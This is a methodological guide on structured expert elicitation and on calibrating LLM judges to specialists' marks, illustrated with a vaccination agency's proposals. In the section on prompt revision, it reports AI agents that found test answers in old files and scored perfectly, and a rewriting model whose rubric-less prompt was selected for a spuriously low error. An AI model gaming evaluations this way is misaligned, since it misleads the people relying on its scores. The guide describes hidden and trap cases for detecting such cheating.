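*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) advises against relying on seniority to choose experts. Age, experience, publications and peer recommendations can help an organiser find people, but they are very poor predictors of who will judge well. The best predictor is a person's record on closely related tasks, which organisers rarely have. The guide therefore recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds who can all understand the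 questions, although accuracy improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12.

The agency could create a record by giving its specialists a few test questions with known answers. The pharmacy trial in which free rides added no benefit beyond reminders would make a good test question for any specialist who hasn't read it.

Someone can also be an expert on one rubric item and a layperson on another. An epidemiologist may know how well reminders work but not whether a school would let nurses use its gym after hours. One fix is to ask experts how familiar they are with what they are judging. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), reviewers of research projects rated their familiarity with each topic from 1 (never read about it) to 5 (published on it repeatedly or as first author).

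It isn't clear how much it matters whether experts judge answers in their own specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave to chatbots' answers to health questions. They found that grading within one's own specialty had no detectable effect on disagreement, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

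### Designing the rating task

Specialists should mark proposals without seeing the judge's marks, one another's marks or the author's name. Si and colleagues also made reviewers promise not to use AI tools. That rule is worth copying, because if a specialist asks a chatbot for help, the agency is paying the specialist for a second model's opinion.

Several people should read each proposal, because when there are only two readers, a disagreement has no majority. Most disputes in the physicians' data had this problem, since 94% of the answers had exactly two graders. Suppose six specialists each have time to read 50 proposals. That makes 300 readings, enough for three readings of each of 100 proposals. Six specialists can form 20 different trios, so the staff can give five proposals to each trio. Every pair of specialists then has 20 proposals in common, enough to notice if one of them is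 reading the rubric differently from everyone else.

The staff could also mix a few already graded proposals back into each specialist's pile some weeks later. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell a lasting difference of opinion from a grade that would have changed on another day. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined a difficult class of breast biopsy repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

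Specialists may score the same proposal differently, so absolute scales need written descriptions of what the scores mean. On the form that Si and colleagues used, an overall score of 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold of a major AI conference, and 10 means the top 5% of published ideas on the topic. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, because a specialist who scores everything two points too high will still choose the same proposal from each pair. But they don't show which proposals are good enough to fund, so pass/fail marks on specific criteria may be a reasonable compromise. In the physicians' data, consistent differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks.

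Specialists should give a sentence or two of reasons with each mark. If a specialist writes "no money for transport" about a proposal that budgets for transport on page three, the staff can catch the error, which they could not do from "fail" alone.

The experts' stated confidence is useful too, but how to use it is less clear. The Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, lists as an open question whether weighting people's ratings by their confidence would improve model training. Dropping unsure marks raises agreement among the experts but also tends to remove the hardest proposals, so a judge that the agency tests on the remaining proposals will look better than it is.

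### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to get a group answer from experts without bringing them together. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, four of the experts were economists, and the first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs.

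Brown (1968), in *DELPHI PROCESS*, explains the procedure with a forecast of world population in 2000:

1. Each expert privately writes down an estimate and rates their own competence on the question.
2. The organisers send everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. The experts revise their estimates if they wish and give reasons.
3. The organisers send the new figures with a summary of the reasons for high and low estimates, and the experts criticise those reasons.
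4. The organisers send the criticisms, and the experts give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a variant in which experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the responses must defend or reconsider them. This draws out unusual knowledge, but it also means that an expert who alone has the right answer must do more work than several who agree on a wrong one.

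Delphi reliably brings answers closer together, but whether it makes them better is less certain. In the bomb study, the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from about 100 to 1 to about 3 to 1 over five questionnaires. Brown reports a 1964 RAND test with almanac questions, in which one group received feedback over four rounds and another answered twice without it. Feedback produced a sharper consensus, but the group that received it was no more accurate in the second round than the other group. In another experiment, students who used Delphi to forecast 16 economic series did better than students who talked freely. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The agency therefore can't take convergence after feedback as evidence that the specialists have found the right answer.

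### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private answers but lets the experts talk between rounds:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence from 50% to 100% that the truth lies in that range.
2. A facilitator shows everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group doesn't try to reach a consensus.
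3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. An analyst averages the second estimates.

Experts give the extremes first so that they don't anchor on their best guess. Because they choose their own confidence levels, the analyst rescales the ranges before comparing them. With best guess B, lowest value L, highest value U, stated confidence C and target confidence S, the new limits are

lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

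upper = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose a specialist thinks that home visits would lead 10 more people per thousand to get vaccinated, and is 60% confident that the true number is between 4 and 25. At 80% confidence, the range becomes 2 to 30.

In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the density of starfish on a reef. The average of their first answers was 10.16, because one person's estimate was far above the others, which were all 0.50 or less. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. This shows how discussion can remove a gross error, but it isn't strong evidence for the whole protocol, because taking the median of the first answers would also have removed most of the error.

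A group using IDEA can handle about 15 to 20 questions in a day. Collecting the estimates takes two to six weeks, after two weeks to four months of preparation, so the agency can't use it for 100 proposals. IDEA is also designed for questions of fact. The staff could use it to estimate a few quantities that many proposals depend on, such as how many people would accept a home visit, and give the results to both the specialists and the judge.

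### What discussion adds and what it can spoil

Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested discussion on 5,180 people at a live event (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, 2017). Participants first worked alone to answer eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

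The main analysis covered the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Answers from one or two groups were no more accurate than the average of the same 5 or 10 people's answers without discussion, so the benefit depended on combining answers from several separate conversations.

Little of the gain came from people having a second chance to think. On questions nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also simulated seven simple ways a group could combine its members' first answers, including taking the median and weighting people by confidence. The real groups were more accurate than all seven. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

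Discussion brought the members of each group closer to agreement but pushed the groups' averages further apart. The groups therefore didn't all move towards the same mistake, and averaging across them cancelled much of the error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a finding that small groups can be more likely than large ones to judge correctly, depending on how biased their members are. The agency would probably do better with three pairs of specialists than with one meeting of six.

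Unlike a random crowd, vaccination specialists have read the same papers, and discussion can't correct a mistaken belief they all share. If the behavioural scientists who expected free rides to beat plain reminders had talked to one another, they might only have become more certain.

Discussion can also replace several opinions with one. Suppose each of six specialists has a 30% chance of wrongly passing a proposal. If they judge independently, all six will pass it less than 0.1% of the time. If five of them defer to a respected chair, all six will pass it 30% of the time, and the unanimous verdict will look like strong evidence. The staff should therefore collect private marks before and after the discussion and keep both.

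They should also measure the human baseline between people who haven't talked to each other, since members of the same group will agree partly because of their discussion. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this with AI safety researchers in *TASTE*. Agreement across separate pairs was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards among strongly confident answers.

### Why experts disagree

Two specialists may split on a proposal for several reasons, and more careful rating removes only some of them.

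| Cause | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | One specialist missed the transport budget | Rereading the proposal |
| Missing knowledge | One has read a trial that the other hasn't | Sharing the trial |
| Unknown fact | Nobody has tried home visits in the region | Trying them |
| Values | One wants to reach the most people, the other the worst served | A decision by whoever is accountable |

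The staff can find out whether the two specialists disagree about facts or values by asking both to estimate the same quantities. If both expect the same number of vaccinations at the same cost but still give different verdicts, they disagree about values.

Unclear material seems to cause a good deal of avoidable disagreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain.

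Physicians may still disagree about unsettled medicine. They were marking whether an answer met a criterion, and they may well agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Unclear material explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't account for most of the rest. Even so, having someone fill the gaps in a proposal costs much less than paying three specialists to guess what it means.

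### Combining the marks

Suppose five specialists have discussed a proposal, and three still pass it while two fail it. A majority label records a pass. This method is simple and works well when the minority is mistaken, but it records a 3–2 split the same way as a 5–0 vote.

A weighted label counts specialists with better records more heavily. As with model judges, if errors are independent, a pass from a specialist who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one from a 70% specialist multiplies them by about 2.3. One 90% specialist therefore outweighs two 70% specialists, whose passes together multiply the odds by 5.4, but not three, whose passes multiply them by 12.7. Setting these weights requires each specialist's record on questions with known answers. The weights make sense only for questions of fact, because being good at predicting uptake doesn't entitle a specialist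 to decide whether rural patients should come first.

The third option is to keep the whole distribution, here 60% pass. The choice affects which judge scores best. Scored against the majority label, a judge that is certain of a pass gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one that says 60% gets 0.16. Scored against all five marks, the certain judge gets 0.40 and the other gets 0.24. Keeping the distribution also lets the staff see whether a judge's verdict matches a minority of specialists or none of them. Five marks give only a rough estimate of how specialists in general would split, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

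For disputes about values, the agency could have specialists estimate reach, cost and who benefits, instead of combining their verdicts. The agency's board would then decide how much each factor counts.

### What expert judgement predicts

When experts label a proposal that nobody has carried out, they are making a forecast, even if they are careful and unanimous. Si and colleagues tested such forecasts on research ideas about prompting language models. Experts had written some of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the others. Reviewers had scored all the ideas in an earlier study.

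The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic they had chosen, 19 from people and 24 from the model. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. These are the average scores out of 10:

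| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone carried them out, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four criteria. Afterwards, their scores fell significantly more and ended up lower than those of the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

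Individual ideas' scores before and after were also barely related. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 among human ideas and −0.09 among the model's. Both estimates are imprecise. With 19 ideas, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, so the study can't rule out that experts have some useful foresight, though it makes it hard to believe that they have a lot.

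The written reasons help explain the drop. Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it did. The second group also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first group had almost entirely overlooked. For six of the model's ideas, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of the planned human raters to save time and money, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. A vaccination specialist scoring a proposal could similarly assume that the clinics would open on time and people would come.

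Experts may have become warier of such ideas since then. In the more recent study by Zhong and colleagues, reviewers marked AI proposals down most on expected success and least on presentation. However, the reviewers were comparing the proposals with papers that researchers had completed, which is a harder standard to meet.

### Experts or outcomes as the standard

The case for calibrating to outcomes is that they are what the agency cares about. Unlike extra labels, they can reveal an error the specialists share, such as the belief in free rides. Outcomes can also show which specialists deserve more weight.

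Expert judgements are cheaper to collect than outcomes. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour and a $600 bonus to carry out projects, or about $2,700 for a typical project before computing costs, compared with $50 for a review. Outcomes are also noisy, since a good vaccination programme can fail in a mild flu season. And they exist only for proposals that somebody funds, so if a judge wrongly rejects a kind of proposal, there may never be evidence of the mistake.

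Outcome measures can be poor standards. *TastyBench* tests models on predicting how quickly research papers gain citations, but notes that citations may be a flawed measure of a good project. Similarly, an agency that counted only vaccinations would favour interventions that reach people who were about to get vaccinated anyway.

A cheaper compromise is to use judgements from experts who have seen the results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. A judge sees only the proposal, while the reviewers had read the finished paper. The "after" scores in Si and colleagues' study are of this type too. Such scores are still opinions, and they partly reflect how well the researchers did the work. The agency could build a similar set from evaluations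 of past vaccination programmes by having someone describe each programme as it looked before it began.

A funder can also learn from its own decisions. If it funds five proposals this year, it can first ask every specialist and the judge to predict the uptake of each. It could choose one of the five at random from those the judge rejected. By spring it would have the start of a track record, which organisers rarely have when they choose their experts.

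## Adjusting a judge to match expert judgements

The agency now has a lenient judge and its specialists' marks on 100 proposals. Methods for correcting the judge need anywhere from a handful of marks to thousands. Whichever method the staff choose, they shouldn't use the same marks to adjust the judge and to test it, because an adjusted judge looks better on the proposals used to adjust it than on new ones. So they set aside 50 of the 100 at random for testing and use the rest to adjust the judge.

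### The experts' rubric

In the first step, which requires no marks, the specialists write the rubric or correct the staff's version, and say which faults are fatal and which are minor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running model judges on contracts, compliance reviews and computer code. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live login details and silently discarded every error, and called the error handling defensive. Another judge failed an AI reviewer that had correctly flagged an illegal three-year contract term, because the reviewer hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon. A rubric line about discarded errors might have helped the first judge. Telling it to be more careful probably would not have, since it had found the fault and mistaken it for a strength.

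A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement with experts, though. Wahi's judge had a rubric from the start but matched the reference score exactly on only 25 of 54 code directories. Han and Kim's rewritten clauses brought judges closer to one another but not to the experts. A rubric also reflects the habits of whoever wrote it. If two specialists who both work in city clinics write the agency's rubric, it may penalise measures that only make sense in the countryside.

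### Rated examples

The staff can also put a few marked proposals in the judge's prompt. Xiao and colleagues did this with exam questions. For each new answer, a program searched a bank of past answers for the five most similar in meaning and added them to the prompt, labelled right or wrong. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the examples raised accuracy on answers from Llama 3.1 8B from 78.0% to 81.1% and reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.16 to 0.10. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, they lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 74.3%.

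Those five examples came from a bank of about 10,000, with labels from an answer key. The agency's bank has only 50, so the nearest match for a proposal about evening clinics may be one about school posters. There is also less evidence that adding examples helps on questions without an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton got mixed results from doing so.

Some of the benefit may not come from the ratings. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave a judge randomly chosen answers without ratings. Its scores matched the target scores best with eight answers, the most they tried. Perhaps seeing a range of answers helps the judge learn what is typical. However, each target was the score from 1 to 5 that a model had written the answer to deserve, not an expert's score.

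Examples can easily make a judge copy one person's habits. If all five examples come from a specialist who dislikes cash rewards, the judge may start failing every proposal that offers them. Drawing the examples from several specialists reduces this risk.

### Revising the prompt after studying mismatches

With a few dozen marks, the staff can run the judge on the marked proposals, read the ones it got wrong, look for a pattern, change the prompt and run it again. Wahi went through six rounds of this with the code judge, which scored directories from 1 to 5:

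| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter score definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A cap on the score for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar leak in frontend code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after | 28 | 0.57 |

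Four rounds of sensible edits to the rubric did not improve the judge. The only gain came from changing the order of the judge's output while leaving the rubric the same. When the score comes first, the model generates a number and then a justification for it. Wahi concludes that a judge may not follow the rubric's text but must produce its output in the specified order.

That explanation is plausible, but round 6 beat round 1 by only three directories, and rerunning an unchanged test in this project typically moved the result by up to one case. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match the engineers had scored the other 39, so most of the table measures agreement with another model. A judge that already reasons before it answers may also gain less from the new order.

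The 15 human-scored directories give the clearest example of the risk in tuning a judge to a few experts' scores. A prompt tuned on them matched the engineers' scores on 12 of the 15 (80%), but matched the reference scores on only 51.9% of the full set. If it kept its 12 matches, it matched only 16 of the other 39 (41%). The model-made labels may account for some of that drop, but a gap this large suggests that the prompt was fitted to those 15 directories as much as to the engineers' standards.

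Letting a second model rewrite the prompt makes this worse. In an early version of Wahi's system, the rewriting model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the engineers' average, the error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the prompt with no rubric as the best. Only a human audit caught the mistake, though kappa would have revealed it immediately because it would have been 0.

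Wahi now hides some cases from the rewriting model and checks that scores on them rise too. In the largest test, of 100 cases, a revision to an AI agent's prompt raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones. Some tests also include a case with an absurd reference answer that no honest analysis could produce, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The idea came by accident, when agents that had found the answers in old files scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test that included such a case. Without the files, they scored 68%.

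### Dropping items the judge can't mark reliably

Some rubric items are too vague for any judge to mark consistently. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, remove them with a filter that uses no expert labels. At least three judges mark each item on the same answers, and the item gets a score:

measurability = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers marked)

The added 1 and 2 prevent an item from passing based on only one or two answers. If the agency's judges agree about an item on 45 of 50 proposals, it scores 46/52, or 0.88. If they agree on 35, it scores 0.69. With a threshold of 0.80, the item stays in the first case but not in the second. The judges then settle each remaining mark by majority vote.

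An earlier method kept an item only if the judges agreed on every answer, which discards good items when a judge makes a chance error. If three judges are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on any one answer about 86% of the time, but on all of ten answers only 21% of the time.

On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised the judges' kappa with people from 0.604 to 0.743. That is a large gain for a method that uses no human labels, but some of it probably comes from making the test easier. The 0.743 covers only the items the filter kept, so it doesn't show that an answer's total score moved closer to a lawyer's opinion. On two sets of financial tasks, the filter discarded more than half the items, keeping 367 of 819.

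The filter also can't detect an error that all the judges share. On the legal tasks, the judges passed between 55.6% and 62.9% of the marks, while people passed 47.1%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering doesn't fully remove this mismatch. The correlation between an item's measurability and agreement with people was weak (0.13), but it was above 0.55 on the financial tasks, where the reference labels came from a model.

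The filter uses no expert labels, so it can't pick up the habits of a few experts, but it may drop the items experts care about most. For example, the agency's judges might well disagree about whether "evidence supports the promised effect", the item that catches polished information campaigns. Before deleting such an item, the staff should ask the specialists to mark it or define it more clearly.

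Chen and colleagues also shorten rubrics by choosing items that separate good answers from bad. If a share P of answers passes an item, the item's usefulness for ranking is roughly proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when half pass and 0.02 when 98% do. On one set of financial tasks, 49 items chosen by a refined version of this rule reproduced the full ranking as accurately as 131 items chosen at random. A shorter rubric takes less computing, but the agency should keep an item such as "the proposal is legal" even if almost every proposal passes it.

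### Fitting a curve from the judge's scores to the experts'

If the judge gives graded scores, the staff can leave it as it is and translate its scores. Platt scaling does this with two fitted numbers, α and β, as in Terven and colleagues' correction to raw probabilities:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

Here s is the judge's score and p is the estimated chance that a specialist would pass the proposal. If the agency's judge scores out of 10 and the fit gives α = 0.8 and β = −6, a score of 9 means a 77% chance of a pass, a 7 means 40% and a 5 means 12%.

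Isotonic regression allows a curve of any shape as long as it never goes down. Suppose the judge gave each of the scores 6, 7, 8 and 9 to ten proposals, and the specialists passed 10%, 40%, 30% and 70% of them, respectively. More of the 7s passed than the 8s, so the method pools the two groups and gives both a pass rate of 35%.

This freedom is risky with few labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic fits memorised the labelled examples when the judges produced only a few distinct scores, and that Platt scaling was the most robust default. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a straight-line correction with a much more flexible one. With 100 labels, the straight line reproduced the spread of the reference scores better, and the two methods tied on error per answer. With 1,500 labels, the flexible method was better on every measure. The agency has 50 labels,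 so it should use Platt scaling.

Even a simple curve usually improves a judge's scores. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), ordinary logistic regression on a small number of human labels was consistently more accurate and better calibrated than the raw verdicts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models scored diagnoses about one point lower than expert panels did on a five-point scale. The study fitted an isotonic curve to 330 panel scores and applied it to more than 10,000 evaluations. The average gap fell to zero, but isotonic regression always produces a zero average gap on the data used to fit it, so this result doesn't show how accurate the individual scores are.

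Correcting a judge's scores with a curve doesn't change their ranking. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), 14 of 17 correction methods significantly reduced the judge's error, but the median rank correlation between its scores and people's was 0.494 both before and after. The agency would get a better estimate of how many of its top 20 proposals deserve funding, but the same proposals would be in the top 20. Changing the ranking requires a second input. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds the length of the answer, so a long proposal and a short one with the same raw score can get different corrected scores. This improved the ranking because the judge had been favouring long answers.

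Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can capture little about the specialists except how strict they are and how sharply their verdicts change with the judge's score. The strictness it captures can still be one person's habit. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) deliberately reproduces one user's strictness by mapping a judge's scores onto the scores that user has given in the past. The agency would do the same by accident if one severe specialist supplied most of its marks.

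### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains the judge model on labelled examples until its verdicts match the labels. The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. *JudgeLM* (2023), an early fine-tuned judge, was trained on 100,000 judgements that GPT-4 wrote at a cost of about $4,000, so it learned GPT-4's standards rather than those of experts. At the $50 per review that Si and colleagues paid, 100,000 expert judgements would cost $5 million.

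Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 answers per model, again labelled using an answer key. Training Qwen3-8B on one model's answers raised its accuracy in judging that model's answers from 74.1% to 79.2%. Training it on answers from eight models raised the accuracy to 82.0%, which suggests that it learned something general about wrong answers as well as one model's quirks.

A fine-tuned judge can go out of date when the generator improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem, using answers from older, weaker models. These judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them, so the drop can be only partly due to better answers being harder to judge. Those judges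 also did fairly well on the older answers. All the judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training.

Of these methods, fine-tuning can absorb the most from a few experts, including their favourite phrases and their dislike of certain formats. With only 50 proposals, the judge would mostly memorise them, so the agency shouldn't fine-tune. An organisation with thousands of labels on one subject could fine-tune a judge, then fit a curve to adjust its scores for each new subject. When Xiao and colleagues moved their judge from exam questions to trivia, refitting its scores on about 700 answers (5% of the trivia set) made it as accurate and well calibrated as a judge trained on trivia.

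### Correcting an average without correcting each verdict

Sometimes the agency only needs a total, such as how many of the 400 proposals are good enough to fund, or whether a new generator produces a larger share of good ones. It can correct a total without finding out which verdicts are wrong.

The judge's *sensitivity* is the chance that it passes a good proposal, here 0.9. Its *specificity* is the chance that it rejects a bad one, here 0.8. If θ is the true share of good proposals, the share q that the judge passes is

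q = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge passes 136 of the 400 proposals, so q is 0.34 and θ is 0.14/0.70, or 0.20. That makes 80 good proposals, although the formula can't identify which ones they are. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model judges and added a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

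With these error rates, the raw share is too high when fewer than two-thirds of the proposals are good and too low when more are. A generator with 20% good proposals appears to have 34%, and one with 90% appears to have 83%, so the raw figures understate the difference between them.

A judge that often agrees with experts still needs correcting. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of answers, its average score for a generator can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − r. At 90% agreement, the judge could overrate one generator by 10 percentage points and underrate another by 10.

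### Prediction-powered inference

A second method corrects the average directly, and it works for scores as well as pass/fail verdicts. The staff take the judge's average on everything and add the average difference between experts and judge on a labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + (experts' average − judge's average, on the labelled answers)

Suppose the agency's judge passes 34% of 10,000 proposals. On 200 proposals that the specialists have marked, the judge passes 35% and the specialists pass 21%. Subtracting this 14-point difference from 34% gives an estimate that the specialists would pass 20% of the 10,000.

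If the judge is poor, the estimate is still right on average but less precise. *PPI++* (2023) improves on this by choosing how much weight λ to give the judge:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all − judge's average on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The program picks the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so the estimate is essentially never less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. For the agency's judge, the best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.21 + 0.5 × (0.34 − 0.35), or 0.205.

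Both formulas assume a random labelled sample. If the staff send the specialists only the proposals that looked doubtful, the difference on those won't match the difference on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents one of several recent methods for cases where the choice of what to label next depends on earlier results.

The labels must also be new to the judge. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the labelled data. A judge whose prompt the staff tuned on 50 proposals will agree unusually well with the specialists on those 50, so the correction will be too small. The agency therefore needs to calculate the correction from the 50 marks it put away. For a fitted curve, it could instead split the marks into five parts and score each part with a curve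 fitted to the other four.

### How the number of labels limits precision

The agency can use the judge on any number of proposals, but the margin of error depends mostly on how many the specialists have labelled. The margins below are in percentage points at 95% confidence. They assume a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8, a true share of 20%, a random choice of proposals to label and an unlimited number of judged proposals.

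| Expert labels | Experts' average alone | Sensitivity and specificity formula | Prediction-powered, with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 | ±15.1 | ±8.9 |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±10.7 | ±6.3 |
| 200 | ±5.5 | ±7.6 | ±4.5 |
| 800 | ±2.8 | ±3.8 | ±2.2 |

Surprisingly, the middle column shows that with this judge, the agency would do better to ignore the 10,000 verdicts and report the specialists' own pass rate than to use the sensitivity and specificity formula. The formula divides by 0.7, which magnifies every error in the estimates that go into it. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the formula can be more accurate than using expert labels alone, even in the best case, where half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, was good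 enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

The weighted version of prediction-powered inference does better, but the saving is modest. With the agency's judge, 100 labels are worth about 154. (At λ = 1, they would be worth no more than 100.) The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the experts':

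labels saved, as a share = ρ²

For the agency's judge, ρ is 0.59, so it saves about 35% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the labels. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. An agency that wants to halve its margin of error still needs four times as many labels.

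### New generators and new subjects

Suppose the agency's generator improves until half of its proposals are good. The judge now passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 55%. The formula using the old sensitivity and specificity still gives the correct share, (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.50. Subtracting the old difference of 0.14 gives 0.41, which is too low, because a lenient judge makes fewer mistakes when there are fewer bad proposals to pass. Lee and colleagues recommend the sensitivity and specificity formula for this reason, even though its margins of error are wider.

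That advice depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, and a new generator can easily change them. Suppose the new generator's proposals are no better than the old one's but are more persuasively written, so the judge's specificity drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The judge then passes 42% of the proposals, and the old correction gives an estimate that 31% are good. The agency would report that its share of good proposals had risen from 20% to 31%, when it was still 20%.

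*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, barely better than guessing. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

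With separate labels for each model, prediction-powered inference estimated that Gemma was ahead by 14.9 points, which is the right direction but three times the true gap. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the separate correction put it 0.9 points behind. The judge's error rates for the two models on these questions were not detectably different, so checking for a difference would not have revealed the problem. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between models.

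The agency should therefore have its specialists mark a new random sample whenever it changes the generator or moves from flu and COVID-19 to a subject such as measles. Changing the judge takes less work, because the staff can run the new judge on the proposals the specialists have already marked and recalculate the correction, as long as they haven't used those marks to tune the new judge.

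## Testing whether a judge can stand in for experts

The agency has adjusted its judge and now wants to know whether it can pay for fewer specialist reviews of proposals. Specialists disagree with one another, so no judge could agree with all of them. The staff need to test whether the judge's verdicts are about as good as another specialist's. That comparison is easy to get wrong, and some published studies leave it unclear.

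### What a fair comparison needs

The staff should test the judge on proposals they didn't use to adjust it, such as the 50 they set aside. Choosing among judges also counts as adjustment. If the staff try ten prompts on the 50 test proposals and report the best score, some of that score is due to luck.

They also have to calculate the human baseline in the same way as the judge's score. Suppose three specialists and the judge each give the right verdict on 80% of proposals and make independent errors. The judge is then exactly as good as a specialist, but the figures for agreement differ a good deal:

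| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One specialist with another | 68% |
| Judge with one specialist | 68% |
| Judge with the majority of three specialists | 74% |
| One specialist with a majority that includes their own vote | 84% |

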